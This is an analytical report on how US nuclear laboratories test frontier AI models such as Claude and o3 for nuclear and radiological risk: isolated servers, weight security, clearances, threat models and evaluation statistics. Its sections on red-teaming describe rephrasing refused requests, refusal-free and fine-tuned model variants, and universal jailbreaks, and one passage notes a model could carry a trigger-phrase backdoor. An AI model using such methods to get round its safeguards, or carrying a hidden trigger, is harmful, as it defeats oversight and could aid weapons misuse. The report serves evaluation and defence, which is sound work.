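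A political dispute can still stop the work. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NNSA told its teams the following Monday to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and issued stop-work orders to the company. The court blocked the President's order on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation in September, and The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked for a rehearing. NNSA has not said whether the pause covered its nuclear tests or, if so, when they resumed. A copy of the model on a government system would have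 kept running during the pause, but nobody would have had permission to use it.

Los Alamos took the supercomputer route with Venado, although the laboratory uses the machine for research. OpenAI announced the partnership on 30 January 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). It planned to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model". The o3 weights arrived in May, and on 28 August, seven months after the agreement, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April and its successor, GPT-5, in early August, so a danger test that started on Venado on 28 August would have examined a model OpenAI had already replaced.

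NNSA lists studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" among the work planned for Venado. The second item concerns safety, but neither NNSA nor OpenAI describes the installation as a test of what o3 might tell someone trying to build a bomb. The installation could host such a test. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia already share the machine, and Vox found that users reach the chatbot from their desktop computers, so many of the right experts have access. Testers would have to compete with other users for time. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how fast people had come to depend on the chatbot.

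Venado's move to classified work also cut off several unclassified research projects, which is one reason Los Alamos wants two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Vox describes one as meant for weapons research and the other for less secret science. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) presented plans for Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build both machines with Nvidia chips.

A small server would free the testers from other people's schedules. Its main limit is memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves only about 128 for the conversations. A larger model would need several linked servers, or the laboratory could compress it by storing each weight less precisely, though this can change the model's answers. The small server suits open-weight models best, because the laboratory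 can download one without negotiating over custody and nobody gains much by stealing a copy.

In December 2025, as it looked for more capacity, NNSA asked AI developers, cloud providers and universities for ideas on developing and running AI on classified systems, with replies due in January (NNSA, 2025). Commercial options are growing too. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon has opened a Secret-level cloud for companies' classified work. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run CoreWeave's AI systems in SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence agencies.

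### Could the early tests use Restricted Data?

On 30 June 2026 NNSA announced its Secret/Restricted Data cloud, calling it the first cloud environment "to receive enterprise authorization" for such data. The announcement raises doubt about the tests of Claude two years earlier, because the Top Secret level of Amazon's older cloud did not by itself permit it to hold Restricted Data.

The word "enterprise" probably refers to approval across NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites. If so, an official could have approved Amazon's older cloud for a single project, and NNSA's statement would still be true. Alternatively, no cloud may have had permission to hold Restricted Data before 2026. Testers could then have asked only questions that revealed no nuclear secrets, so they could not have given Claude part of a secret design to see whether it could supply the rest. A correct answer might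 still have put Restricted Data on a system that was not allowed to hold it. Testers could have avoided the most sensitive subjects and recorded their judgements on a separate DOE system.

The evidence is mixed. NSM-25, signed six months after the work with Claude began, directed DOE to seek to develop tests that used Restricted Data, which suggests that the existing tests fell short of that in some respect. But NNSA would have had little reason to use a Top Secret system for questions and answers it expected to be harmless. Anthropic describes the setting only as "a secure environment".

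The new cloud removes part of the obstacle for later tests. It is approved for Secret Restricted Data but not for Top Secret, so the most sensitive design information has to stay elsewhere. NNSA plans to use it for engineering, simulation, data analysis and its first Genesis Mission projects, but has not said it will test commercial models there.

### How the isolated model differs from the public one

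A closed network has no internet access. In 2024 this made little difference to a test of Claude, whose public version could not search the web until March 2025. Leading models now work as agents that search, write and run programs, and correct their own mistakes over many steps. A copy without those tools may do worse than the product on sale, so testing it would understate the help the public could get. The laboratory can restore some of the missing abilities by installing approved programming tools and a searchable library of public documents. The library will go out of date, but it gives every model tested the same material to search.

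The serving software on a classified system is often older too, because each update needs review before staff can install it. An older version may support only shorter conversations or handle tools badly. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also change a model's wording, even when the weights are identical.

A model's government version may be designed with different safeguards from its commercial version. The filters on Anthropic's commercial models can sometimes intervene during a conversation. Claude Gov, the company's version for national security customers, has a more limited monitor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The choice of version can matter a good deal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention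 was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out suitable access.

A test on Claude Gov would therefore measure what the model can do better than what a member of the public could get from it. Missing safeguards make the isolated copy look more dangerous than the public product, although missing tools make it look less dangerous, and the two errors may not cancel out. Both models in the 2024 pilot were commercial releases, but NNSA and Anthropic have not disclosed which filters were running during the tests.

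Testers can start looking for differences by asking the developer to describe both versions in full: the exact model, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, the setting that controls randomness, and the filters and tools. Public announcements aren't precise enough for this. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model on Venado as o3, while NNSA's nearly identical text referred to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models".

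The next step is to ask both versions the same unclassified questions with tools switched off. Suppose the public version answers 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and the isolated copy answers 74 per cent (invented figures). If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is about 1.9 percentage points, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be about 5.9 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

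Testers cannot detect a difference in safeguards from accuracy alone, so they also need to compare how often each version refuses borderline but unclassified requests. They can then switch the public version's tools back on and measure how much its scores rise on open scientific problems. These comparisons should include nuclear physics from published textbooks, because questions about history or law would not trigger a filter that reacts only to nuclear subjects. Testers cannot put the classified questions to the public version, so they have to assume that two versions which agree on the open questions would also agree on the classified ones.

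### Protecting the weights and the secrets

A developer that hands over its weights has to trust the government's guards, locks and employees. Keeping the machine off the internet helps, since a remote thief cannot reach it directly. Even on a connected system, capping outgoing traffic at one megabit per second would make stealing a terabyte take about three months. Insiders and removable drives are still risks, and the laboratories have had trouble with both. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up weeks later behind a copying machine.

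Encryption limits the damage from a lost drive if the key travels separately. The laboratory can also require two people to be present whenever anyone copies the weights, and some recent AI chips can keep a model encrypted except while it is inside the processor. The harm from a theft depends heavily on timing. Stealing an unreleased model could save a rival developer months of work, while an older model that OpenAI or Anthropic has already replaced is worth less. Testing before release gives the government the earliest warning of a danger, but it also means the company hands over the model when it is most valuable.

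The government, by contrast, worries that the company's software will carry secrets out. Commercial programs commonly report errors, check licences or download updates over the internet. An isolated network keeps those messages from getting out, but staff still have to find and disable such functions, partly because a program may stop working when it cannot connect to its maker's servers. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so the model does not learn from the testers' questions. If the laboratory fine-tuned a copy on secret documents, however, it would have to treat that copy as classified and could never return it to the company.

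In the Anthropic case the Pentagon went further and argued that a hostile company could hide back doors in its model or disable it during a military operation. The government's files did not explain how this would work. By the time of the ruling in August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A developer, or an intruder in its training system, could in principle train any such model to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers might never type that phrase. Keeping the model away from the internet and from other classified files limits the damage this could do.

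Anything the testers or the model write on the classified system stays there until a trained reviewer clears it for release. That includes error logs, which can contain parts of the conversation that caused the fault. A developer's engineers would normally ask for the log to diagnose a crash, but here the laboratory has to bring in an engineer with the right clearance or reproduce the fault on an ordinary computer with harmless questions. When the test ends, the developer needs proof that the laboratory has destroyed its copy of the weights.

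These precautions protect the classified machine but not everything around it. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an essay from a Washington think tank, argues that bringing AI companies into the nuclear laboratories creates new openings for spies. Much of the work beforehand takes place on less protected systems, such as cloud services for sharing data and computers for preparing it. An attacker could also target a partner with weaker security rather than the laboratory itself.

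The essay's more unusual argument is that these shared systems could lead to escalation. If a foreign intelligence service broke into one only to steal commercial AI technology, American officials might mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and retaliate much more strongly than they would against ordinary industrial espionage. CSIS recognises that this danger might also deter some attackers. It recommends continuing the partnerships while requiring strict identity checks for access to shared scientific data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

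Neither DOE nor the AI companies appear to have answered the essay publicly. Its argument applies most strongly to research partnerships, in which laboratories and companies exchange data for years and may train new models on it. A danger test can involve much less contact. The company delivers a finished model, the laboratory questions it on an isolated system, and no nuclear data goes back to the company. The risk that an intrusion will be misread is greatest during preparation, when the weights of an unreleased model sit on an ordinary network beside files addressed to a nuclear weapons laboratory. A developer can reduce this risk by preparing the delivery on a separate machine and keeping the test questions off its own systems.

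## Clearances for testers and company staff

Even when a model runs on an isolated machine, anyone who reads a classified question or answer needs a security clearance. Most weapons experts at the laboratories already have one, but the developer's engineers, who know the model best, usually do not. Clearing an engineer can take far longer than the test itself.

| Person | Work that needs a clearance | What they can do without one |
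|---|---|---|
| Weapons expert | Write secret questions and judge the answers | Write questions from published physics |
| Laboratory test engineer | Run the tests and read the logs | Build and rehearse the test software on an ordinary computer |
| Cloud operator | Maintain machines that hold secret questions and answers | Prepare software and spare parts outside, or work under escort with secret material out of sight |
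| Developer's employee | See the questions or the detailed results | Prepare the weights, train laboratory staff, fix faults that staff can reproduce with harmless prompts, read an unclassified report |

A developer can have its model tested even if none of its employees hold security clearances. Its staff need clearances to attend the testing or to learn exactly what the model got right.

### Q, L and the need to know

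The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order last amended in October 2024, sets the current rules for individuals. Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances cover National Security Information and Formerly Restricted Data, but not Restricted Data, so an intelligence analyst with only a Top Secret clearance may not see even a Confidential page of American weapons physics. Access to Restricted Data requires an L or a Q, which the order calls "access authorizations". An L covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, and other information up to Secret. A Q covers Restricted Data at every level and everything a Top Secret clearance covers.

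A Q clearance requires the same grade of background investigation as a Top Secret clearance, so an analyst who holds a Top Secret clearance has already passed the hardest part of getting a Q. Secret Restricted Data requires a Q because nuclear secrets can be so damaging. According to the Federation of American Scientists, disclosing Secret Restricted Data would do about as much harm as disclosing other information classified Top Secret.

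A clearance makes someone eligible for access to classified information, but they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that their work requires the particular information. The Department of Energy (DOE) divides some weapon data further into "Sigma" categories with their own approvals. DOE's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets separate access rules for Sigma 14 and 15, which concern the features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. A developer's engineer could therefore hold a Q clearance to keep the server running without being allowed to read the test results.

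The need-to-know requirement also limits how far ahead a developer can plan. DOE's security offices may not process clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work, so a developer cannot have engineers cleared in case a laboratory wants to test a model next year.

If someone already holds a clearance from another agency, DOE must normally accept that agency's investigation and decision, provided they meet the level DOE needs. It can refuse if the earlier clearance was temporary or if new adverse information has emerged. DOE must decide within five working days of its security office receiving the case, not counting time spent fetching old files or making extra checks. In ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Security Clearance Reciprocity* (2020), a security officer at a DOE contractor wrote that moving from Top Secret to Q usually took one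 to three months, though that experience predates the current order.

A visitor on a short stay may not need a Q clearance. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) allows a US citizen with a suitable final clearance from another agency to see Restricted Data during a classified visit. A senior federal official at the site must check the clearance and approve the access. The visitor receives a briefing and cannot take classified notes away, and the access ends with the visit. This would suit an engineer who holds a Top Secret clearance for the developer's Pentagon work and has to help with the test for a week.

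### How long a new clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. According to the most recent figures from a DCSA official, reported by ClearanceJobs, a Top Secret case takes 243 days on average. The investigation takes 97 days, adjudication (deciding whether the findings justify a clearance) takes 126, and the rest of the process takes about 20. Adjudication also takes longer than investigation for a Secret clearance, at 117 days compared with 59.

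Other official processing times are shorter, mostly because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report, gives 57 days for a Top Secret investigation with that exclusion, the fastest in over a decade. With the same exclusion, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for the whole Top Secret process for industry in the quarter ending in December 2025. The later figure of 243 days covers all cases, so the increase does not show that the process slowed. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has found that this reporting contains inaccurate and incomplete statistics, and that nobody measures some of the time at the start of the process.

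These figures are only a guide to how long a Q clearance takes, because DOE's own employees adjudicate its cases and its queue could be shorter or longer than DCSA's. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* reported that DOE's adjudications got modestly faster in the first half of fiscal year 2025.

Suppose a laboratory receives a model on 4 January 2027 and has 30 days to test it, the limit in the rescinded 2024 memorandum. One of the developer's engineers applies for a Q clearance the same day. At DCSA's average processing times, the paperwork is complete on 24 January, and the test ends on 3 February, ten days into the investigation. The investigation finishes on 1 May, and the answer comes on 4 September, 213 days after the test ended. Even if the investigation took only 57 days and DOE decided the case the day the investigation finished,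 the answer would come on 22 March.

An engineer who already held a suitable Top Secret clearance could have a decision by 11 January if DOE met its five-day limit and needed no extra checks. DOE can also grant temporary access, at its discretion, when an operation or contract is urgent. For an engineer with neither, the company would have needed to apply around 6 May 2026 to have them ready on 4 January. It would also have needed a specific classified project to justify the request, at a time when the model might not have existed yet.

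### The company's own clearance

The timeline also depends on the developer already having a facility clearance, which is DOE's approval for an organisation to take part in classified work. DOE may process an employee's application at the same time as the company's, but cannot grant the employee's clearance before the company's.

A government office or a cleared contractor must sponsor a company's application for clearance, and there must be an actual or proposed contract that includes DOE's security clauses. Under the December 2024 order, the company must be organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories, have a reputation for lawful conduct, and have an approved security plan. It must appoint a senior manager responsible for the work, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats. One person may hold all three posts, but anyone who holds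 one must be a US citizen, work for the company and be cleared to the same level as the company.

A developer can avoid the cost of a vault by registering as "non-possessing". Its employees can then hold clearances and work with classified information at the laboratory, but none of it enters the company's offices. If the developer already has a final Top Secret facility clearance from another agency, the Department of Energy can use that approval for work with Secret Restricted Data, but it does not accept another agency's interim approval.

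DOE can issue its own interim facility clearance while the company's officials wait for their personal clearances, if everything else is complete. The details may change because DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August, moves the department towards security measures that depend more on the risk of each activity.

### Foreign money and foreign researchers

Before granting a company a facility clearance, DOE reviews its foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to determine whether a foreign owner, lender or customer could gain access to secrets or interfere with classified work. The company describes its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. According to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, the February 2026 version has nine questions, and a "yes" to any of them opens a review by DCSA, which handles the Pentagon's cases.

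Under DOE's December 2024 order, which was written for an earlier version of the form, an AI developer could easily have to answer "yes". A company would do so if a foreign investor held at least 5 per cent of it. It would also do so if 30 per cent of its revenue came from foreign sources, which a company selling chatbot subscriptions around the world could reach without any foreign shareholders. A third condition is that at least 10 per cent of the voting shares are registered in a way that hides the real owner. Shares on a stock exchange are commonly registered this way because brokers hold them in their own names.

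Foreign ownership through venture capital can be harder to explain. DOE's security office may find a developer ineligible if a foreign fund owns part of it and nobody can identify the fund's investors. A developer that often raises money may have to address its foreign ownership repeatedly, because it must report significant changes in that ownership and, before reaching a deal, some negotiations with foreign investors.

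Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding that shareholder from classified matters is normally enough. If a foreign investor can appoint a director but does not control the company, the company needs a security control agreement, under which cleared directors and a permanent committee oversee the classified work.

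Foreign control requires stronger measures. The foreign owner can transfer most of its rights to cleared US citizens, or keep some say in how the business is run under a special security agreement. Under such an agreement, the government must generally also find that releasing Restricted Data to the company serves the national interest, though some companies with ties to close allies are exempt. DOE resolves any remaining doubt in favour of security, and a company under foreign influence cannot get an interim facility clearance.

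Company staff must be US citizens to hold a Department of Energy (DOE) clearance. Dual citizens can apply, and DOE does not treat dual citizenship alone as a sign of a counterintelligence problem. A non-citizen can receive a Limited Access Authorization only in rare cases, when a mission urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no suitable US citizen is available. Even then, the person may see only information that the United States could release to their country of citizenship. This bars nearly all non-citizens, except some British citizens, from seeing nuclear weapon designs. AI developers recruit heavily from abroad, so the researcher who best understands why a model gave a dangerous answer may be legally barred from reading it.

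### Working with few cleared people

A small cleared team gives a developer the most direct view of the results. When OpenAI announced its Los Alamos partnership, it said researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Such a team can watch the test, spot a badly configured model and judge whether a finding is serious. But its members cannot explain classified details to uncleared colleagues, who have to act on the team's advice without knowing the full reasons for it. Even a request to remove one narrow subject from the training data could reveal what the testers found.

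The team also needs continuing classified work to keep its clearances. When an employee no longer needs access, the sponsor has three working days to notify DOE's security office, which then has three more to withdraw the clearance. Restoring it within 24 months is simpler than starting again if the investigation is less than seven years old and nothing worrying has happened since, but the employee still has to complete a new questionnaire and pass a drug test. This is easier for a developer that takes part every year than for one whose model the government tests once.

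Training laboratory staff to operate the model avoids the company's clearance problem. The developer's engineers can teach them on an ordinary computer, using the same software and harmless questions. But laboratory staff may lack the expertise to recognise a bad prompt or a faulty setting, as someone who helped build the model would. A laboratory physicist may instead take a poor answer as proof that the model lacks the knowledge, which would make the model look safer than it is. The laboratory could reduce this risk by hiring an independent AI specialist. A specialist who works alone as a consultant and keeps no classified material at their own premises needs a personal clearance but no facility clearance.

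Laboratory staff can also rewrite findings at a lower classification, or in unclassified form, so that uncleared engineers can use them. This method reaches the most people at the company but loses the most detail. An engineer may learn that a type of question is dangerous without learning which answer alarmed the experts, and so cannot check whether a fix addresses the underlying problem or only that example. Anthropic worked from this kind of material when NNSA shared a list of nuclear risk indicators with it.

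For a single test, trained laboratory staff and rewritten findings are the most practical option because neither requires a review of the developer's ownership. A cleared team becomes worthwhile when a developer submits models regularly and its engineers need to understand why a repair failed.

Government help with vetting could make such a team easier to assemble. The anti-theft partnerships in section 4(c) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 may include "assisting with personnel vetting". That help could cover employees who guard model weights and never see classified information. It would not in itself give anyone a Q clearance or exempt their employer from the foreign-ownership review.

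Section 5(b) of the memorandum calls for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help agencies. If some already held Top Secret clearances, a laboratory could bring them in for a test within days or weeks. DOE could not clear the others in advance, because it bans clearing a pool of people.

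## Designing and running a classified evaluation

Once the laboratory has installed the model and found cleared experts, testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, what stands in their way and what help would get them past it. They use it to decide what to ask, because a list of hard questions about weapons physics would show how much the model knows but not whether that knowledge would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

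### Who might misuse the model

The same answer can be useless to one person and valuable to another. In *Revolution or Evolution*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) distinguish between "uplift", giving novices skills they lack, and "raising the ceiling", making skilled people more capable. A clear explanation of a textbook topic might help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all, while a correction to an obscure calculation might help only the expert. Their study, funded by a Pentagon agency, drew on a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop with specialists who advise governments.

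NNSA has not published the threat model behind its tests. The four in this table are a reconstruction from open studies.

| Who | Main obstacle | Help that would matter | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person or small group | Almost everything, including material, equipment and practical skill | Explanations a beginner can follow | Whether beginners do better with the model than with a search engine |
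| Skilled group without a state behind it | Material | Expertise the group is missing | Whether the model can answer questions that specialists in nearby fields cannot |
| State with a civilian nuclear industry | Scarce weapons expertise and the risk of discovery | Work that missing specialists would have done | Performance on long technical tasks, checked against secret results |
| State that already has nuclear weapons | Limits of its existing designs | New ideas and faster analysis | Whether an experienced designer learns anything |

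### Is material the real obstacle?

Some specialists doubt that a model's knowledge of weapons matters much. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply. The *Research Update* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, identifies access to this material as the main obstacle for a malicious actor. It suggests that testing the physical and computer security of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, add that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public, which would leave a model little to contribute.

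Both publications came out of workshops that the Forum funded and ran with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, so they are not independent of each other. The organisers looked only at theft and sabotage at civilian sites, partly because it is hard to make progress on weapons development without classified information. Because the project left out weapon design, it cannot show that knowledge of design is unimportant.

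A separate study by Bajema and Zarka, published by the same Vienna centre, reached a similar conclusion about material. It found that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Many of the experts they interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers.

Even if obtaining material is the hardest part, knowledge can still matter, because a group needs both. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, once it has the material, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working device. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that raised the chance of making a working device to 3 in 10 would triple the overall chance without making the material easier to get. But if the group already had a 9 in 10 chance of making the device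 work, even a model that made this step certain to succeed would raise the overall chance by only about 11 per cent.

The dispute therefore depends on how hard the remaining work would be for a particular group once it had the material. Lawrence Livermore's experiment in the 1960s suggests that trained physicists can get far in designing a nuclear weapon from public sources, though the participants built nothing. People without that training have more to learn from a model but are less able to carry out its advice. NNSA's tests also cover radiological weapons, for which the objection is weaker because they need radioactive material but not plutonium or enriched uranium.

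States face different obstacles. A country with its own enrichment plant may already be able to produce the material, but may lack people who know how to turn it into a weapon and a way to keep their work hidden. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that language models may soon replace some of those people, and may even supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how specialists normally gain through experience. This could make a weapons programme harder to detect, because international monitors concentrate on the production of material, which usually needs large plants, while the final stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories.

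Bajema and Zarka also expect technically advanced states to gain the most from AI, but they see reasons for slow progress. AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same teams, and many states prefer methods that have already worked. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's similar argument that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is already widely used commercially, so states are likely to have people who can work with it.

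Neither study measured what an AI model can do. Bajema and Zarka report expert opinion from 2025 and warn that their assessment could change quickly. Allison and Herzog use a formal model that subtracts the world's ability to detect a weapons programme from a state's ability to hide one. They start detection at 50 and hiding at 20, for a difference of −30, because most scholars think detection is ahead. These numbers are not measurements, and Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure the analysis, not a forecast.

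A weapons laboratory can provide some of the missing measurements, at least for one AI model at a time. But if the danger comes from a state, better filters on a commercial product may not be the right response to a bad test result, because a government that wanted to avoid notice could run an open-weight or stolen model without the developer's filters.

### Why test a model against secrets it has never seen?

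Developers train their models mainly on public text and on material they buy or create, so testing them against secret data may seem pointless. Bajema and Zarka lend this objection some support by arguing that a model is only as good as its training data, and that good data on weapons is often scarce, proprietary or classified. If models could only repeat their sources, the main worry would be secrets that had already leaked onto the internet.

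But models can also draw conclusions that appear in no source. In NSM-25, the White House told agencies to reconsider how they declassify documents because AI had extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. The experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted similarly worried that a model might combine many sources to fill in what officials had blacked out of public documents on nuclear sites. Some pointed out that older software could also sift through large amounts of data, so it is uncertain how much the newest models add.

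The same kind of inference may be possible in weapons physics. Allison and Herzog argue that developers make their models good at mathematics, coding and science in general because those skills sell, and that the skills carry over to problems no company meant to solve.

Testers also need classified information to grade the answers, regardless of the model's sources. A correct answer may contradict the published literature, and an answer that agrees with it may contain a fatal error.

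Classified information about threats also helps testers choose their questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers without detailed threat information find it hard to design evaluations or decide what score should indicate a risk.

### Questions, tasks and red teams

The simplest method is a written question set. Experts write each question with a correct answer and a marking scheme, and can group the questions by how easily the public could find the answers. Some answers are in textbooks, others require combining several open papers, and a third group needs a cleared expert to check them. A model that does well only on the textbook questions has learned the published basics. A high score on the third group would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the model had inferred information that isn't in the open literature or had learned from leaked material.

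Software can mark multiple-choice and numerical answers in minutes. A second AI model can mark longer answers, but it has to run on the classified system too, because it reads the same secrets. Experts should mark a sample to find out how often the automatic marker is wrong. NSM-25's requirement for automated evaluations made sense alongside its 30-day limit, since expert marking is slow. If two experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 300 answers, the marking takes 150 hours of expert time.

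Red-teamers go beyond the fixed questions by rephrasing requests the model refuses and following up on partial answers that an outsider might not recognise as promising. Their software should record every prompt, answer and setting, so that another expert can try to repeat a finding and learn whether the model gave a dangerous answer once by chance or would give it every time.

Neither method covers everything that current models can do as agents. To test those abilities, the laboratory gives the model programming tools, a library of documents and a long assignment. The model might have to reproduce a published nuclear engineering calculation, or find errors that the testers have planted in a simulation. Testers should score each stage separately, because a model that completes nine stages out of ten could be very useful to someone who can do the tenth.

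To measure uplift, testers have to compare what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) asked whether a model plays a new role or only repackages what is already online, and whether it can impart tacit knowledge. A randomised trial would be the best way to find out, but it is hard to run on this subject. Testers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 30 and 45 per cent in the earlier invented example, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

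The participants would probably need clearances because they could produce Restricted Data, but cleared laboratory scientists don't represent beginners well. A laboratory could recruit cleared staff from unrelated jobs, or it could give uncleared people a harmless task that needs similar skills and argue that the result carries over to weapons.

A cheaper method is to give a skilled researcher a fixed time, perhaps two hours, to find the model's answer in public sources. If the researcher succeeds, the model has saved time but supplied nothing new. A weapons expert would need to search an offline collection, because typing the right question into a public search engine could reveal a secret.

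Testers repeat the questions on altered versions of the model, including one that does not refuse requests and others that have been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on harmless scientific problems can bring out skills that the ordinary version does not show. Fine-tuning on secret documents helps testers assess a different threat, a state that combines a model with its own weapons data. But it also teaches the model the answers, so a high score would not show that the public version could have worked them out.

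### The NNSA campaign of 2024 and 2025

Red-teaming is the only one of these methods that Anthropic and NNSA have said they used on Claude. The work started in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, although Anthropic was already selling a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic named no models tested after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios in 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that might pose nuclear or radiological risks.

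Anthropic and NNSA began work on safeguards only after a year of red-teaming. The red-teaming informed the list of risk indicators behind the classifier that Anthropic uses to filter for worrying conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic's description of it as an assessment of proliferation risk fits better with what NNSA told Axios in 2024.

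The two sides did not publish the findings or the details an outsider would need to interpret them, such as the number of experts and prompts, the hours of work, and the standard for calling an answer dangerous. It is also unknown whether the testers compared Claude with ordinary search or had access to a version that did not refuse requests.

The public cannot tell whether Claude ever gave NNSA a dangerous answer. The list of risk indicators does not show that it did, because experts could have written much of the list from their own knowledge. In November 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025 it promised to share with the Frontier Model Forum its approach to building the classifier, but its announcement contained no results from the red-teaming.

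### What a clean result can show

Suppose NNSA had announced that Claude gave no dangerous answers to 300 prompts. That is a realistic number of prompts for a test, since Anthropic used hundreds of artificial ones to check the classifier.

A clean result does not mean that the true rate of dangerous answers is zero. If the rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 300 tries is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

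(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of a model's answers to 300 prompts is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1 per cent. This upper bound comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean trials. One dangerous answer among the 300 would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts with no dangerous answers.

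A 1 per cent rate of dangerous answers is high if someone can keep trying. A person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

The calculation assumes that the testers drew their prompts at random from the requests they care about, and that the result of one prompt does not help predict the result of another. Neither assumption holds for expert red-teamers, who choose each prompt based on the last answer and often try variations on the same idea.

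In a hypothetical example, ten experts write 30 prompts each, and the results from the same expert's prompts have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers then rises to about 6.6 per cent. If every answer is harmless, testers cannot check the figure of 0.2 against their own results, because those results do not vary.

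Experts look for weak points, so their success rate may be much higher than that of ordinary users. Finding no successes in 300 expert attacks can be more reassuring than finding none in 300 random prompts, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the model would fail in real conversations. A low average can also hide a serious problem. If one attack in 300 succeeds, the rate is only 0.3 per cent, but anyone who copies that prompt might get the same answer every time.

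For red-teaming, expert effort is often a better measure. The UK's AI Security Institute records how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, says this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A nuclear red team could likewise report how many weapons experts tried, and for how many hours, without getting a dangerous answer. That would measure the strength of the safeguards, but testing the model's underlying knowledge would still require a version without refusals.

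### How a test can mislead

A low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation, such as unclear questions or too little time for the model to reason, makes the model look safer than it is. A sudden rise in scores after a small change to the instructions or tools is a warning sign of weak elicitation. The laboratory can check for this by asking a second team, ideally including an engineer from the developer, to beat the first team's score on the unclassified questions. If the second team does much better, the scores on the classified questions are probably too low as well.

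Graders can agree on almost all answers and still disagree about which ones are dangerous. Suppose two experts read 100 answers and each marks five as dangerous, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, but two people who each picked five answers at random would agree on about 90. The disagreement is clearer among the nine answers that at least one expert marked, since they agree on only one of those. The experts can discuss such cases and rewrite the marking scheme, although colleagues who trained together may share the same mistakes.

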